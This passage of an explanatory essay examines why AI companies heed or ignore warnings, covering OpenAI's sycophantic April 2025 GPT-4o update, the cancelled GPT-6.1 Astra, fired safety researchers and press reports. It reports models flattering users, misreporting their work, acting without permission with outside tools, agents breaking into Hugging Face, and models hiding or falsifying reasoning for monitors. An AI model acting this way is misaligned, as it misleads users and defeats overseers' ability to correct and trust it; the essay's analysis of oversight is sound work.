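State laws such as California's also face opposition from the federal government. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for proposals for a national law to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself; that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

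A state can also sue a company rather than just ask it for disclosure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident and about 80 others that, according to the state's attorney general, showed a "loss of control". In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over internal messages and make employees answer questions under oath, whereas OpenAI can refuse requests from its embedded assessors.

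## What decides whether a company acts on a warning

Most warnings to a company come from testers, advisers, evaluators and its own employees, who, unlike a judge, cannot force it to answer. Some of their warnings stop a launch, while others that are just as accurate change nothing. The difference depends partly on how groups treat people who disagree, which psychologists have studied since at least the early 1950s.

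### Real and assigned dissent

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days. Several of President John F. Kennedy's advisers had privately doubted the plan. One of them, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, later reproached himself for saying so little in the meetings.

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that this and other foreign policy disasters had a common cause. Members of a close-knit group may want to agree so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who objects. Janis recommended that leaders hold back their own preferences at first, invite outside experts, and appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured plan whatever they think of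 it.

Janis's evidence was weaker than the fame of his idea suggests. He chose which disasters and successes to compare, already knowing how each decision had turned out. Anyone who knows that a plan failed can usually find someone who had doubts and kept quiet. Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records that had since become public, and concluded that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson were thinking largely about their political standing. If so, they may have understood the objections and gone ahead anyway. A company may likewise launch a risky product because it wants the revenue, even after hearing every objection.

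Experiments have given the theory mixed support. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, teams whose leader encouraged discussion suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leader announced a preference at the start. Whether a team was close-knit made no difference. The finding about leaders fits the account of a junior employee who told Deng and colleagues about keeping quiet because a manager was "very excited".

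Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, tested one of Janis's remedies, appointing a devil's advocate. They compared groups in which one person really held a minority view with groups in which someone had the job of arguing for it. They tried three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three. This was true even when the advocate believed the assigned position, so sincerity alone doesn't explain the result. People may take an argument less seriously when they know someone was told to make it.

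The experiment measured ideas, and its participants had no product to launch or job to lose. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) came closer to working life by studying 201 employees and managers in groups of three. They looked at whether each group, after choosing an option, mainly asked for information that supported its choice. Real disagreement within the group reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

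A red teamer is in some ways a devil's advocate. The company hired them to find fault, so staff may discount their complaints. But a record of a dangerous answer is equally good evidence whether or not the tester dislikes chatbots. A critic's sincerity probably matters more for questions that staff can't settle by reading a transcript, such as whether it is good for lonely people to depend on software. For those questions, a company would do better to invite someone who doubts the product than to ask an enthusiast to argue against it.

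### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It tried too hard to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

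OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During one stage of training, the model writes answers, receives scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users, and becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

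Changing the weights can reward flattery even if nobody at the company has decided to do so. In an invented example, someone asks whether to quit a job in a rage. A frank answer gets 8 out of 10 on the main score and 4 for popularity, while a flattering one gets 5 and 9. If the main score counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two scores count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.

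OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small number of ordinary users in a trial seemed to like the new version. But none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users. After talking to the new version, some of OpenAI's own expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

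The user trial was a poor check because it partly repeated the mistake made in training. Both relied on what users liked, and people tend to like flattery, so the two had correlated errors, as similar people on a team do.

A larger trial would not have helped much. Suppose 73% of ratings are positive and the update seriously harms 15 users in every 10,000. Even if all 15 gave it a thumbs-down, the share of positive ratings would fall only to about 72.9%. Some of them would probably give it a thumbs-up, because people have no obvious reason to complain about a chatbot that has convinced them they are geniuses.

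#### What OpenAI had foreseen

OpenAI wrote that it "didn't catch this before launch", although it had foreseen the general danger. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Other staff were researching emotional reliance. But nobody had made a test for either problem part of the release process.

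The company seems not to have foreseen what this combination of changes would do. The testers came closest, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy.

OpenAI failed to act on testers' unease when it launched the update, though the warning was weak. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in under a year, and it does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If that happened regularly, launching anyway was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

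OpenAI received an earlier, more specific warning in March 2025. According to The New York Times, Sam Altman and other leaders got a flood of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. That month, OpenAI and MIT published a study finding that the heaviest users fared worst. The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT could prompt people to take a break during very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI didn't act on the suggestion for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

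Those colleagues had a point, since a month-long study could not establish how many people ChatGPT was harming. But a break reminder is easy to add, and a company can remove it the next day if it annoys people, so adding one should require much less evidence than withdrawing a product.

The emails also arrived before the April update, so restoring the previous version could not have solved the whole problem. The Times reports that the MIT researchers later found that a new model did much better in conversations that imitated mental health crises, but still did poorly when people said they felt addicted to chatbots.

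After the April episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would do this based on testers' impressions, even if user trials looked good.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, describes a model that was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than the previous model about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead with a task without permission, sometimes by using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

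Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off, because a model that keeps stopping to ask for permission can become lazy. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy but did not quite meet the company's bar for safety. The news came out a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it had launched models before.

| | ChatGPT update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
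|---|---|---|
| Written standard | The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy | OpenAI had a bar for safety and alignment |
| Test for the problem | None before release | Alignment tests, with the previous model for comparison |
| Result | Good scores and a popular trial, but some uneasy testers | Worse scores on honesty and on staying within the task |
| Outside attention beforehand | Little. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance | A summer of news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems |
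| Decision | Released, then withdrawn within days | Not released |

OpenAI had a written standard in both cases, so having one doesn't ensure that a company acts on a warning. The test results better explain the different outcomes, since OpenAI launched in 2025 when they were good and cancelled in 2026 when they were bad. The cancellation is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a release at OpenAI. It doesn't show that the company would now keep its promise to listen to uneasy testers when a popular model has good scores.

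Outside attention probably helped too, partly by making the standard stricter. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its training for two weeks and raised its alignment thresholds, according to its account of Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August it also slowed work on an earlier Astra model. By September, OpenAI says, a model had to pass an alignment test before the company's own staff could use it. The embarrassing break-in had led to a stricter standard, which GPT-6.1 Astra may then have failed. Because all of this happened within three months, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have released the model under its old thresholds.

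Cancelling was also easier because customers still had the previous model and OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable than the one it cancelled.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board. If the leaders had decided in September that GPT-6.1 Astra was good enough, the public might never have learned of the test results.

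### Whether employees can safely object

Employees often see a problem first, but they also risk the most by raising it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact for it.

The three had been outspoken. Korbak and Balesni had led a well-known paper on catching misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. In summer 2026 they worried that new designs would let models do more of this reasoning unseen. Balesni wrote a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. He says he had permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

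Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, also describes a disagreement over METR. Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak feared METR would get too little access. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal Slack and the encrypted app Signal.

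On 1 September, The Information claimed that a new technique had made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published. The leaders said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally kept employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason it parted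 ways with the researchers.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. They also say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says managers told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

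Wang's case was different. She says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She told the Journal that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

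Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken rules about approved channels, and managers may have enforced those rules more strictly because the three were troublesome. It would help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for using Signal, or for similar mistakes with email, when no safety dispute was involved, but it has not published anything that would settle this. OpenAI did have a real interest in secrecy, since the design of a leading model is worth a great deal to competitors. Anthropic also withholds its designs from METR.

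The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever account is right. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to say nothing to outsiders. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns. Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors what is really happening (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

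If ten employees know about a skipped safety test, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. If seeing a colleague fired lowers each person's chance to 5%, the chance that the evaluator hears about the test falls to 40%. A public firing frightens everyone at once, so having many witnesses offers less protection than it seems to.

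OpenAI's earlier history makes reassurance harder. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling very advanced AI, says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. On the other hand, Korbak had publicly criticised OpenAI while working there and said he was glad to be allowed to. OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. They had feared that it would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but its November agreements with outside assessors, though narrow, included one with METR.

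### Warnings through the press

Employees who don't trust internal channels can go to journalists. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates about the companies' strongest models. They said these models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

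Some sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff were debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared those executives would put profit first.

Mills does not name these people, so readers can't judge their expertise or how common their views are among thousands of employees. But the companies did not deny the problem. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* had said much the same a few days earlier. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It said it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security.

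Anthropic's point is strong, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. Keeping a model internal also makes outside challenge harder, because customers can't complain about a model they have never used and uninvited auditors can't test it. Outsiders would depend almost entirely on embedded evaluators and on employees willing to talk.

The report quickly reached politicians. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. A congressional hearing could give the employees a safer way to speak than an anonymous interview, and would let the companies answer specific claims.

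### When acting costs less than ignoring

Suppose a company considers only its own interests. Let p be the chance it gives to a harm, L what the harm would cost the company, and C the cost of preventing it. The company will act if:

p × L > C

In an invented example, testers warn that a new feature may make users dependent on it. Managers put the chance at 10% and the cost to the company at $100 million, so the expected loss is $10 million. Delaying the feature would cost $20 million, so they launch it.

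Better evidence could change the decision by raising p to 30%, and publicity could change it by raising L to $300 million. If the testers had spoken up a year earlier, when redesigning the feature would have cost only $5 million, the original estimate would have been enough to justify the redesign. Real managers rarely have figures like these, and many care about users for their own sake, but each change resembles something that happened in a real case.

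**Early warnings** are easier to act on. Researchers who received ethics flags after finishing their experiments mostly left their methods alone, whereas Stanford's panel reached researchers when they had only a plan to revise. But OpenAI neglected the break reminder for months even though it would have been easy to add at any time, so a company may not act even when acting is easy.

**A measurable finding** makes it harder for managers to choose a convenient value for p. GPT-6.1 Astra had failed a test, while the testers in April 2025 had only a feeling. A company can turn such feelings into a measurement by deciding in advance how it will respond to them. For example, five testers could judge each update independently, with two or more objections delaying it for a week. If each tester has a 10% chance of objecting to a good update and a 50% chance of objecting to a bad one, this rule will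 delay 8% of good updates and 81% of bad ones. The testers would have to record their views before discussing them, or one confident colleague could sway the rest.

**A named person who must answer** a warning ensures that someone weighs it. A researcher who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 had sent its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports the researcher's testimony that Hassabis passed the pages to two senior policy staff, who did not finish evaluating them before Google signed. This is only the researcher's account, and Google might have rejected the terms anyway. But if one executive had been required to answer in writing before the signing, the company would at least have had to decide whether to accept them.

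**Publication** of a warning raises L, because customers, investors and courts can then see that the company knew about it. OpenAI's well-being council opposed the erotic mode in January, but the company shelved the plan only after the press reported the council's opposition.

**A penalty for ignoring the warning** can come from a law, a contract, a binding promise or bad publicity. Voluntary promises are the weakest of these because the company can withdraw them. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause training models it could not adequately control. Anthropic's argument concerned what happens if one developer pauses while others continue. In terms of the formula, competition had made C too high.

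Each term gives a company a reason not to act on warnings about attachment to chatbots. Companies can dispute p for years because the effect is slow and hard to measure. L is small because someone who gradually stops seeing friends may never blame the chatbot, and the friends are not customers. C can be high because the warmth that makes people dependent is also what they like about the product. A company that considered only its own losses could therefore believe an accurate warning and still have no reason to act.
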